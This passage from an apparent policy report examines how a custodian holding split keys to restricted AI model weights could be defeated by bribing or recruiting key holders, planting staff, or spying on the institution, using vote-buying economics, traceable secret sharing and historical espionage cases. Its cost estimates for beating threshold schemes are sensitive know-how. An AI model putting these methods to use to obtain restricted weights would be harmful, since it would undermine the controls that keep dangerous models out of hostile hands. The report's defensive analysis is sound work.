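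Both cases became known because the schemes succeeded and then collapsed, so they can't be used to estimate how many people refused such offers. Neither involved a well-paid official who had passed a security check. The cases show how small a successful bribe can be, but they are not evidence of what a typical key holder would demand.

### The cost of buying k holders

Roque's access was apparently enough on its own. With a k-of-n threshold, a briber who makes simple offers ("hand over your share and I will pay you this much") has to meet the k lowest prices in the group. Suppose that seven holders have the following prices:

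| Holder | Price |
|---|---|
| A | $20,000 |
| B | $50,000 |
| C | $100,000 |
| D | $400,000 |
| E | $1 million |
| F | $3 million |
| G | Refuses any sum |

Bribing enough key holders would cost $170,000 with a threshold of three and $1.57 million with a threshold of five. The cost rises about ninefold because the two extra holders are harder to corrupt than the first three. The incorruptible seventh holder doesn't affect either figure.

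A briber can cause a denial failure under the five-of-seven rule by paying only three holders to stay away. This would cost at most $170,000. It would probably cost less, because a holder can tell herself that calling in sick is a minor offence, and because the custodian would struggle to prove that she was well.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

The economist Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes may control a committee's decision at no cost. The 2004 working version explains this with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale needs two of the three votes and would cause each neighbour a loss L.

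The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus a further L if that vote is decisive. The table gives one neighbour's result in each situation.

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | a penny |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −L + L + a penny = a penny |
| Both yes | −L | −L + a penny |

Voting yes leaves her a penny better off in every row, whatever she believes about the others, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies. Discussing the offer beforehand does not help the neighbours unless they can bind one another to vote no. The method works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to compensate everyone in full.

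If a key requires five of seven shares, the briber would make this offer to six holders. If all six accept, any five of their shares are enough, so no single holder's share is essential and he owes nobody the large payment. A custodian could prevent this by requiring all seven shares, but then the death or arrest of one holder would make the key unusable.

The neighbours care only about whether the sale goes through, but a key holder also bears the cost c from the bribery condition, which she incurs by betraying the custodian, whether or not her share was needed. Dal Bó's working paper also covers the case where each of the three voters bears a cost c for the act itself. The briber can pay two voters in full, which takes 2(L + c), or pay all three only for the act, which takes 3c, and promise L more to any voter who proves decisive. The briber must therefore spend at least the smaller of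 the two amounts.

The same reasoning gives a price of (k + 1)c for a larger group, because the briber needs just one more acceptor than the threshold. Suppose k is five, c is $200,000, and each holder would give $1 million to prevent the harm from misuse of the model. Simple offers that are sure to work cost 5 × $1.2 million, or $6 million, while the conditional offers cost 6 × $200,000, or $1.2 million.

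The trick therefore works on key holders too, but it makes the bribe cheaper, not free. It removes a holder's concern about the consequences but not her concern about her own conduct. It can sway an official who reasons that the key will get out anyway, so she may as well be paid, but not one who would never hand over a share. The same distinction applies to penalties. If the custodian punishes officials only when a model leaks, the briber can offset the penalty with a promise he never has to keep. If it punishes any unauthorised release of a share, including one that led to nothing, every official who accepts the bribe bears the penalty, and the briber has to compensate all k + 1 of them.

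The briber also has to make his promises believable. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps them, which is plausible for a company that deals with one legislature after another. A key holder cannot sue a briber who fails to pay. She also cannot count the other shares, so he could always tell her that hers was not decisive. An intelligence service that has paid its sources reliably for decades could convince her more easily than a criminal gang could.

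A briber who cannot make such complicated promises can use a simpler version. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* analyses how bribing more members than necessary makes each one less likely to be decisive and therefore willing to accept a smaller bribe. It gives the real example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A key holder who hears that four colleagues have agreed may feel that her refusal would change nothing. The custodian should warn its staff to expect this claim and tell them that it may well be false.

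Dal Bó also considered letting a committee switch to unanimity after hearing the briber's offers. This option alone prevents the briber from capturing the committee for free, and the fewer votes the switch requires, the more the briber has to spend. The custodian could let any holder who suspects bribery require unanimous approval of a request for a few days. Like a delay, this rule works only if the holders have credentials rather than shares of the key, because splitting the key fixes the threshold in advance.

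### Schemes that expose or divide the sellers

Cryptographers have tried to make colluding holders distrust one another, or to make their collusion leave evidence. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied holders who all want to learn a secret and who prefer that as few others as possible learn it. Suppose everyone is meant to broadcast a share at the same moment. A holder can rebuild the secret without sending her own share if enough of the others send theirs. If the others send exactly one share fewer than the number needed, she can stay silent and be the only one who learns the secret. Sending never helps her, so nobody sends. Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody would send a share in that round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that a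 randomised procedure with no known final round can work.

Rational secret sharing offers no protection against a briber or a state that directs several key holders, even if corrupt holders would struggle to pool their shares. Bribed holders want money and don't need to learn the key, so each can hand a share to the briber, who pays them separately. A state can order its holders to hand over their shares, and because rational secret sharing includes no punishment, it would not need to shield them from any.

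Traceable secret sharing is meant to make selling a share risky. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021), imagine a buyer who advertises $100 for each share and promises sellers that no court will be able to convict them. This promise is credible with ordinary secret sharing, because the buyer can ask for a disguised version of the share and the dealer who issued the shares could have forged any evidence. In the paper's scheme, each share has one part that lets the dealer trace a seller and another that the dealer does not know, which protects honest holders from false accusations. Investigators can trace a seller only if they obtain the buyer's software and the submitted shares, either by posing as the buyer or by seizing them.

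In *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem made tracing practical for Shamir's standard method and reduced what investigators need. They consider a group of fewer than k holders who sell a program that contains their shares and rebuilds the secret once the buyer adds the missing ones. In the two-of-three example from the start of this report, the secret was 7. Suppose the holder of the point (2, 15) sells a program containing it. Investigators enter an invented point, (3, 10), and the program draws a line through the two points and returns 25, where the line crosses the vertical axis. They then enter (3, 11), and it returns 23. Raising the invented point by 1 lowers the answer by 2, which happens only if the hidden point is at x = 2. In the real scheme, each holder's x is a random number from an enormous range, so finding x identifies the seller.

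If k or more holders collude, they can rebuild the key and sell it, and nothing in the key shows who sold it. The method therefore deters only individuals and smaller groups. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that escape all the earlier tracing methods, and proposes stronger ones. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries.

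A related design by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, can trace a full quorum that sells a decryption program. The quorum can avoid being traced by keeping the program and anonymously decrypting files for the buyer. Boneh, Partap and Rotem suggest that buyers may dislike this arrangement because the sellers would see the contents first and could exploit them. That would hardly deter a buyer who wants a restricted model. Such a buyer may need only one decryption, of the working key that unlocks the weights, and would lose little if the sellers saw that key too.

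Tracing also depends on a court that can punish the seller. A state that has bought shares for its own use would keep them in a government laboratory, out of investigators' reach. Even if investigators obtained them, the state could bring its agent home and refuse to extradite her. The proof might still help the custodian persuade other member states that a breach had occurred.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that relies on colluders to provide the evidence against one another. The holders pay deposits, and any illegal reconstruction of the secret leaves at least one participant with a proof that can cost another her deposit. Colluders could try to avoid producing this proof by using multiparty computation, a technique for calculating a result jointly without showing one another their inputs. The scheme therefore makes reconstruction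 depend on a huge number of hashes, small scrambling calculations that one computer does quickly but that are impractically slow to do jointly. At least one colluder has to do them alone, and the record of that calculation is the proof.

The scheme assumes the holders do not trust one another. If a single adversary controls k shares, nobody has a reason to report anyone, and Dziembowski and colleagues state that security is then impossible. The proofs also become meaningless once the holders have lawfully reconstructed the secret. This is acceptable for a sealed bid, which becomes public anyway, but an AI custodian might use the same key many times and need to keep it secret. It would have to issue new keys and shares after each reconstruction, or never reconstruct the key outside secure hardware. A later version by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) covers colluders who rely on a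 trusted third party, but still assumes that no large group of them trust one another.

Colluders can also punish informers. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) considers colluders who each pay a deposit into their own fund and lose it if anyone informs, which it compares to the mafia's threats against members who talk to the police. The paper proves that no reporting scheme can withstand a large enough retaliation deposit, even if informers are anonymous. But an official deposit of D from each holder can defeat retaliation deposits of up to roughly (k − 1)D, where k is the threshold. With a threshold of five, official deposits of $100,000 would protect against retaliation deposits of up to about $400,000. A government could spend far more than that or imprison an informer's brother, so a state that shields loyal agents and punishes disloyal ones also defeats reporting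 schemes.

### Raising the price

Higher pay is the obvious remedy where low wages have made staff cheap to bribe. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain? (2025)*, which concerns the people who validate cryptocurrency transactions, lists it first among the general defences because someone with more to lose demands a larger bribe. But the effect depends on the chance of detection. A raise of $50,000 a year for an official with ten years left to serve adds $500,000 to what she would lose if caught, but if she sees only a 10 percent chance of that, it adds just $50,000 to the bribe she would demand. In the earlier example, increasing that chance from 10 to 20 percent would add $150,000 without any raise. Good pay is still worth having because it reduces the number of officials with urgent debts, but it is an expensive substitute for detection.

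A deferred pension that the official forfeits for misconduct costs less than the same sum added to everyone's salary. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives (2024)* evaluates the cryptocurrency equivalent, a deposit that participants lose for misbehaving, and notes that it protects only against provable misconduct. Misconduct is harder to prove when the share is a piece of the key, which a holder might copy at home without leaving evidence, than when it is a credential, which leaves a signed log entry when used to approve a request.

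Financial disclosure makes bribes more likely to be detected after the fact. Key holders would declare their assets, debts and outside income each year, and perhaps their spouses' too, so that investigators could look for unexplained money. This works best against large or repeated payments, which also matter in long-term spying. It would probably have missed Roque's 15,000 reais, part of which reached him by courier. A key holder can also avoid detection by asking for the money to be paid abroad, to a cousin, or after she retires. An attacker could use disclosure files, like the results of financial checks before hiring, to find key holders who are in debt, so the files need the same protection as other personnel files.

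Rewarding key holders for reporting bribe offers looks more promising, because it affects the briber before he has bought anything. If each holder has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting an approach, a briber has a 17 percent chance of approaching five of them without being reported. If each has a 60 percent chance, his falls to 1 percent. A conditional offer needs six holders to accept, which gives him another chance to fail. The reward need not match the bribe, since most holders who would refuse anyway need only a reason to report the offer. Some of them will keep quiet if reporting means months of interviews and a career on hold, so how the custodian treats them may matter more than what it pays.

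People who have already accepted something from a briber have the most to report. *Proof of Diligence (2024)*, which deals with collusion among computers that check cryptocurrency transactions, concludes that an informer needs both a reward and compensation for what she loses by betraying the others. An official at a custodian would mainly lose her job and possibly her freedom. An amnesty for officials who confess before any harm occurs would prevent much of that loss. Roque's second payment came two weeks after the first, and he could have confessed in between if he had believed it would help him. The custodian would have to limit the amnesty to each official's first confession, or officials could take one bribe after another and confess each time.

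Rewards can also encourage false reports. An official could arrange for a friend to offer her a bribe and split the reward, or falsely accuse a rival. *F3B (2022)*, a scheme for holding back the contents of cryptocurrency transactions, requires an accuser to submit a deposit and mathematical proof. An employee reporting a conversation in a bar has no such proof, and a deposit would discourage her from reporting it. Paying a modest fixed sum for any credible report, and a larger one only if investigators identify the briber, would reduce the gain from inventing an offer. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems (2019)* warns of a worse abuse, in which people who secretly control the whole key use its contents to frame honest holders. Someone else's possession of a holder's share should therefore not count as proof that the holder sold it.

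Limits on later employment are meant to stop bribes that take the form of a job. A company that wants a model could hire a former key holder as an adviser at three times her old salary, even if neither had ever mentioned a key. The custodian could bar its officials from working for AI developers for, say, three years after they leave, and pay them something during that time. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* proposes a much longer wait before departing validators recover their deposits. Withholding part of a key holder's pension for several years after she leaves would serve the same purpose. Replacing her key share and credential on her last day would also leave her with no working access to sell.

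An official on loan from a government is harder to guard against bribery, because she expects to return to that government and it decides her next posting. The custodian can hardly forbid her to go back to her civil service, and a promotion there looks the same whether she earned it or received it for handing over a key share. If the government will also protect her from prosecution, she has almost nothing to lose by obliging it. The bribe then has to overcome little more than her own reluctance, and she may feel none if she believes that she is serving her country.

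## Recruiting and planting staff inside the custodian

A one-off bribe buys a single act, but an intelligence service that recruits a key holder can use all her access for as long as she keeps her job, and she can advise it on which colleague to approach next. The service may spend months getting to know her before it asks for anything, and it can combine money with friendship, flattery, or appeals to her politics or an old grievance against her employer. If one of these stops working, another may keep her cooperating.

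Her price also falls after the first betrayal. Once she has handed over one share, she already risks her salary, pension and freedom, so handing over a second adds little to the penalty, and her guilt probably fades with repetition. Refusing also becomes dangerous, because the service has proof of what she did. She can keep working for the service for a long time even if the custodian watches its staff fairly well. If the custodian had an independent 5 percent chance of catching her each year, she would still have a 42 percent chance of going undetected for 17 years.

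### The Walker spy ring

The closest precedent for a corrupt key holder is John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. The Navy scrambled its messages with machines whose settings changed every day, and key lists told radio operators which settings to use. An outsider needed both the machine and the list to read the messages, much as a thief would need both an encrypted weights file and its key to run a restricted model.

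Walker's job gave him access to secrets. He held a top secret clearance for much of his service, repaired cipher machines and worked as a radioman on two missile submarines, according to the press report *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. In 1967 his restaurant was failing and he had debts he could not cover, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), so he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington on his own initiative and offered to sell secrets. Prosecutors first charged that the spying had begun in 1965, but later accounts date the first sale to the end of 1967.

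In early January 1968 he left a package of keys for the KW-7, the Navy's most widely used cipher machine, at a hiding place in Virginia, according to the history blog Station HYPO. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* and its KW-7 equipment. The armed services knew the machine was compromised but, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, had always assumed the Soviets could not read the messages without the key lists. A custodian would make the same assumption each time it left encrypted weights in a state it did not trust.

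Changing the keys every day did not help, because the Navy issued each new list to its radio staff and Walker could copy it when it arrived. A custodian that replaced all its key shares every month would have the same weakness. A share stolen last year would be worthless, but a recruited key holder would still receive each new one.

The Soviets paid Walker about $4,000 a month. In 1974 he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and his best friend. *Espionage Trial Focuses on Whitworth's Intent* reports that Walker testified he had been vague about the buyer, suggesting organised crime, a military publisher or an ally such as Israel. He said he never told Whitworth the truth in 11 years. Intelligence officers call this a false-flag approach.

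Whitworth had trained in almost every part of Navy communications and served at sea and ashore. *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open* reports that the government said he received more than $332,000, or about $30,000 a year. He still had access after Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and lost his own. Walker also drew in his brother Arthur, a retired naval officer who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on an aircraft carrier. A threshold rule relies on key holders deciding separately, but Walker had recruited the other three men from his family and close friends.

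People close to Walker brought the ring down. In 1984 the FBI began to receive anonymous letters signed "RUS" from a man who hinted that he had betrayed his country and was deciding whether to betray his friend. The government attributed the letters to Whitworth, according to *Spy Ring: The Untold Story of the Walker Case*. The FBI offered to meet the writer and pay his travel costs, but he broke off the exchange. Walker's former wife, Barbara, reported Walker that November. His Soviet handlers had warned him that she was the weak link, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). Before the arrest, agents persuaded Barbara and the couple's daughter Laura to take polygraph tests, according to FBI Studies (2015). In May 1985 agents tapping Walker's phone heard him tell his mother that he would miss a favourite aunt's funeral because he had something to do. They followed him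 to a drop site that weekend and arrested him on 20 May.

The letters are evidence in favor of offering the kind of amnesty that might have tempted the Brazilian IT worker Roque to confess. Whitworth apparently wanted a way out but did not trust the one he was offered. He was later sentenced to 365 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*. Walker, who testified against Whitworth, received a life sentence with a chance of parole after ten years.

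Estimates of the damage grew. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reports that officials called it serious but not catastrophic in June 1985. *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying* reports that Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected that summer, said the keys had let the Soviets decipher a million messages and would have been devastating in a war. Prosecutors used his account to argue for a long sentence, so they had reason to present it at its strongest. But the Navy made its assessment within weeks of the arrest, before it could have known how much the Soviets had read.

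Nearly 900,000 of the roughly one million people in the Navy department held security clearances, so Navy Secretary John Lehman first announced a cut of 10 percent, with a reduction by half to follow. He also ordered strict enforcement of an existing rule requiring two people to be present when secret documents are destroyed. The armed forces later applied two-person integrity to top secret cipher keys, so that nobody could be alone with them at any stage. According to Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Laura Heath, an army major, asked in a 2001 thesis why the Navy's system was so defenceless against one sailor acting alone. Much of the reason must be that a sailor could be alone with the keys long enough to copy them.

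### How typical Walker was

In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US Defense Department's personnel security centre, compared 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Money was the most common motive, though it became less dominant after 1990. Divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause, came second. Disgruntlement and ego followed, and both became more common over time. Many had several motives, and coercion was rare.

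Some insiders volunteer to a foreign service, as Walker did, and others are recruited by a friend, as Whitworth was. Training key holders to report suspicious strangers would do nothing about an official who approaches an embassy herself, and little about one whose best friend asks for a favour.

Herbig could study only people whom the authorities had identified and whose cases had become public. This may make volunteers look more common than they are, because a person who contacts an embassy may be noticed by police watching it or end up dealing with an undercover agent. An intelligence service that picks its own target can be more careful. Motives are also hard to establish after an arrest, when a defendant may claim she was coerced and a prosecutor may emphasize greed.

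The finding that coercion was rare is the least safe to apply to a custodian. The families of most Americans who held secrets lived in the United States, where foreign police could not arrest them. Many of a custodian's key holders would have parents, siblings or children living under the governments most interested in the keys. The Houthis' detention of UN employees shows how easily a government can detain people who live under its control.

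### Applicants with false identities

To plant someone inside a custodian, an intelligence service has to get its own person hired, but it does not have to change anyone's loyalty. In April 2022 the Netherlands refused entry to a man with a Brazilian passport in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira, who had come to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The court was then investigating possible war crimes in Ukraine and in Georgia, where Russia had fought a war in 2008.

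Cherkasov had spent more than a decade building the false identity. He had studied at Trinity College Dublin and at Johns Hopkins University in Washington, where a professor who believed in the identity wrote him a reference for the court. His degrees and reference were genuine, although his name and childhood were invented. The Dutch sent him back to Brazil, where a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison for using false documents. A higher court later reduced the sentence to about five years.

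The International Criminal Court had accepted Sergey Cherkasov as an intern before the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD, stopped him. AIVD warned that he could have gathered information, looked for people to recruit and perhaps entered the court's computer systems. An intern at a custodian would hold no key share, but could learn who did. A custodian would depend on its member states for similar warnings, and the state that planted the applicant would not provide one.

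Some applicants get in with less than ten years of preparation. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check by using a real American's stolen identity and an altered photograph. The company noticed when he began loading malicious software onto his work laptop, and said he had not gained access to its data. He may mainly have wanted the salary, which is how North Korea usually profits from these schemes, but a spy could be hired the same way.

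AI companies now treat planted staff as a continuing problem. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people after they joined. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has hired from the American intelligence community for roles that watch its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. An international custodian could hardly copy this, because China would suspect former American intelligence officers of recruiting the staff they watched, and the United States would suspect former Chinese officers of the same.

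### Herman Simm

The Simm case shows how an international body can acquire a spy through a member state. Russia's foreign intelligence service recruited Simm, a former Estonian police chief, in 1995, the year he joined Estonia's defence ministry. He rose to run the office that protected the country's classified information. When Estonia joined NATO in 2004, that office became responsible for the alliance's secrets in the country, so Simm oversaw the rules for protecting them from spies.

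Russia recruited Simm in Estonia, but for NATO he was an infiltrator, because he already worked for Russia when the alliance began to trust him. NATO had not hired him and relied on Estonia's judgement. A custodian would face the same problem with officials on loan from governments and with the national offices that handled its documents.

Simm's handler posed as a Portuguese businessman. According to press accounts, investigators began to uncover the ring after the handler approached an official in Lithuania, who reported him. Estonia arrested Simm in September 2008, after he had spied for about 13 years, and a court sentenced him the following February to twelve and a half years for treason. Since one report from another country could expose him, member states have reason to share what they learn about such approaches, though sharing it widely would also tell any remaining agents what the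 investigators know.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 28 September. OpenAI staff found it, wrapped in toilet paper, two days later. He had no authority to use the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and relations with governments. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

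About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026). OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files on a copy of the recorder's memory card, so it is not known whether the device captured any conversation. The company said on 13 October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

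A recorder in a custodian's meeting room would probably not capture a key either, but it could reveal the date of the next key ceremony or a key holder's travel plans. The alleged questions to the assistant matter for the same reason. If a custodian lets every employee search its calendars and floor plans, an infiltrator on staff can do much of their preparation through those searches.

No charge connects Alfozan with a foreign state, but prosecutors have pointed to Saudi ties. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to hire him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI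 engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse called the offer problematic.

His lawyers gave innocent explanations for most of this. They said he had bought the family's original tickets for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and had an interview for American citizenship the next month. They also said that the military official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of her visa, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

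Tse first ordered Alfozan held until trial, then released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation was complete. The trial should begin in January 2027.

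The case is therefore evidence of an alleged insider threat at an AI company, but not yet of recruitment or infiltration by a state. It also shows how hard it is to distinguish recruitment or infiltration from the ordinary ties that people living abroad have to their home countries. In a custodian with staff from dozens of countries, many honest employees would have relatives in government and job offers from home. The custodian could ask staff to declare such contacts routinely, so that an undeclared one would be a reason to investigate.

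### Loyalty to a government and to the custodian

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits member states not to try to influence them. A treaty creating a key custodian would presumably include a similar rule, but the history of the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, suggests that the rule would not be enough to keep governments from influencing the custodian's staff.

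The Soviet Union lent its nationals to the UN Secretariat for fixed periods, made them hand over part of their salaries and decided what work they would do when they came home. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee published an estimate that about a quarter of them were intelligence officers. The estimate came from a Cold War rival, but there was firmer evidence for some cases. In 1978 an American court convicted two Soviet employees of the Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, of trying to buy naval secrets.

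The Americans also recruited inside the UN. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat and UN under-secretary-general, secretly gave the CIA information for more than two years before he defected in 1978. The US government also screened the loyalty of its own citizens at the UN under a 1953 executive order, which a federal court ruled unconstitutional in 1986. So the danger to a custodian would come from democratic members as well as authoritarian ones, and from foreign governments as well as an official's own.

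The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows why a government has so much power over an official it seconds, or lends, to an international organization. Yakimetz, a Soviet official in the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract expire, treating his secondment as a reason not to keep him, and the International Court of Justice let the decision stand in 1987. Officials have a strong reason to obey their governments if they know they may lose their international jobs by breaking with them. A custodian should employ its key holders directly, on contracts that their governments cannot end.

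National law can make helping an intelligence agency a legal duty. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 states that citizens shall support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends, especially abroad, and the Chinese government denies that it obliges people to spy. A key holder with family in China might comply rather than challenge a demand in court. Democracies also have compulsory powers, though they usually apply them to companies. An Australian act of 2018 allows agencies to order communications providers to give technical help and makes it a crime to reveal the order. Critics feared that agencies could use the act to compel individual employees without their employer's knowledge, but the government denied this.

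The custodian's treaty could release key holders from such duties and require each member to change its laws to match. That would give a key holder a legal reason to refuse and would make a secret order a breach of the treaty. It would not protect her from a government willing to break the treaty, particularly if she could not prove that the order existed.

### Appointing key holders by nationality

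One argument for considering nationality when choosing key holders is that people from rival countries, such as the United States and China, are unlikely to conspire on behalf of either government and have a reason to watch each other. Limiting the number of holders from each country also reduces the damage a government can do by giving them orders. If a key has seven shares and five are needed to use it, no country should supply more than two of the holders. A government that controlled two holders could not use the key, and if it withdrew them, the other five still could. Governments may also refuse to join a custodian if none of their own people can see what happens inside it.

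Nationality is nevertheless a poor guide to who has been recruited. Walker and Whitworth were Americans who worked for the Soviet Union, Simm was an Estonian who worked for Russia, and Shevchenko was a Soviet citizen who worked for the United States. A custodian that balanced its staff by nationality would have counted each of them toward the country they were betraying, and would have counted Cherkasov, a Russian with a false Brazilian identity, as a Brazilian.

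Excluding the nationals of distrusted countries would also turn away far more honest people than spies. Suppose one in 500 applicants from a distrusted country is an agent, compared with one in 2,000 from elsewhere. The exclusion would reject 499 honest applicants for each agent it stopped, and the intelligence service behind that agent could send someone with another passport. The exclusion would be hard to defend in an organisation that needs the excluded country as a member.

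How easily a government can plant someone depends largely on who makes the appointment. If each government nominates its own key holder, it can send an intelligence officer under his real name. If the custodian chooses from open applications and limits the number from each country, a government has to get its candidate past people it does not control. The limit should take account of where an applicant's close relatives live and which governments she has worked for, since these may show more than her nationality does about who can put pressure on her.

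The most powerful members might still insist on nominating key holders. The custodian would then be safer assuming that each government controls its nominee's share than relying on an oath of independence. The nominees would act openly as national representatives, and their governments' conflicting interests would protect the key. This arrangement makes loyalties explicit, but it fails if the governments strike a deal, and it doesn't stop one of them from recruiting another's representative.

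## Espionage against the custodian as an institution

An intelligence service that fails to recruit a key holder can try to get the key through the institution that employs her. It might break into the custodian's computers and show the key holders a false request, which they approve in good faith. It might secretly own the company that makes the hardware security modules, and so know the key before anyone splits it. It could use microphones in the walls to learn when the next key ceremony is. If it can get its preferred candidate appointed director, that person may be able to change who holds the key shares.

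A threshold rule does little against attacks on the institution itself. It forces an attacker to win over several key holders, but an attacker who compromises the institution can instead tamper with something that they all rely on, even if they are all honest. For example, if the key holders all see the same false information on their screens, five of them will approve a request as readily as three.

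### Break-ins and eavesdropping at international bodies

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence interrupted a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that was targeting the chemical weapons body OPCW in The Hague. The Dutch civilian intelligence service and British agencies had helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The OPCW was then running tests for the investigation into the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the four men had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, and were operating from a Citroën parked outside the hotel next to the OPCW. A Dutch official said they had not breached the OPCW's security. The Netherlands expelled them, and Moscow denied the allegations, according to The Times of Israel's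 *US indicts 7 Russian spies over hacking as West blasts Moscow cybercrimes* (2018).

The United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, the GRU sent people to a target's location when hacking from Russia had failed to capture passwords or had yielded only accounts with too little access. In 2016, two of the men allegedly took over the Wi-Fi of a Lausanne hotel during an anti-doping conference and got into a Canadian official's laptop. Their colleagues then used the official's credentials to enter his or her organisation's network in Canada. Equipment the team abandoned in The Hague held a record of connecting to that hotel's Wi-Fi.

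No court has tried the men, so the charges remain accusations. But the Dutch caught the team with its equipment in place, so the attempt on the OPCW is unusually well documented. The men also planned to travel on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analysed chemical agents for the OPCW. A custodian would similarly have to protect the hotels where its key holders stay and the outside laboratories that assess restricted models.

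Less is known about two intrusions at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had nearly admitted Cherkasov as an intern in 2022. The court detected the first in September 2023. Five weeks later the ICC (2023) described it as a targeted and sophisticated attack aimed at espionage, but could not confirm who was responsible. In late June 2025 the court detected another attack, which the ICC (2025) said it had contained. The court did not say what the attackers wanted or whether they had compromised sensitive information, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new 'sophisticated' attack*.

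The court may have had good reason to say so little, since a full account would show the attackers what investigators had found. A custodian would have to disclose more, because its members would need to know whether an intruder might have used a key. Intruders can also alter files. Steinbrecher's *ICC data breach (2023)* quotes the court's prosecutor, who warned a month before the first intrusion that altered data could obstruct justice. An intruder at a custodian could alter a model's safety assessment.

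### Pressure through the leadership

Eavesdroppers may be looking for grounds to remove an institution's leader. Linzer (2004), in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Iranian diplomats and Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and was searching them for material that would help to oust him. Her sources were three unnamed American officials, and the CIA refused to comment, so the interception is credible but officially unconfirmed. Officials who had read the transcripts said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing, though some thought ElBaradei was trying to help Iran. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had always assumed that such eavesdropping took place.

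The United States needed just over a third of the votes on the IAEA's 35-member board to block a third term for ElBaradei, but it could not find a willing rival candidate, and the board reappointed him in 2005. Three years earlier, the United States had needed only a vote of the member states to remove Bustani from the OPCW. The rules for appointing and dismissing a custodian's director are therefore part of its security. If a simple majority of members can replace the director, and the director can replace the key holders, that majority can eventually control the key, no matter how many holders must agree to use it.

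### Inspections as cover for spying

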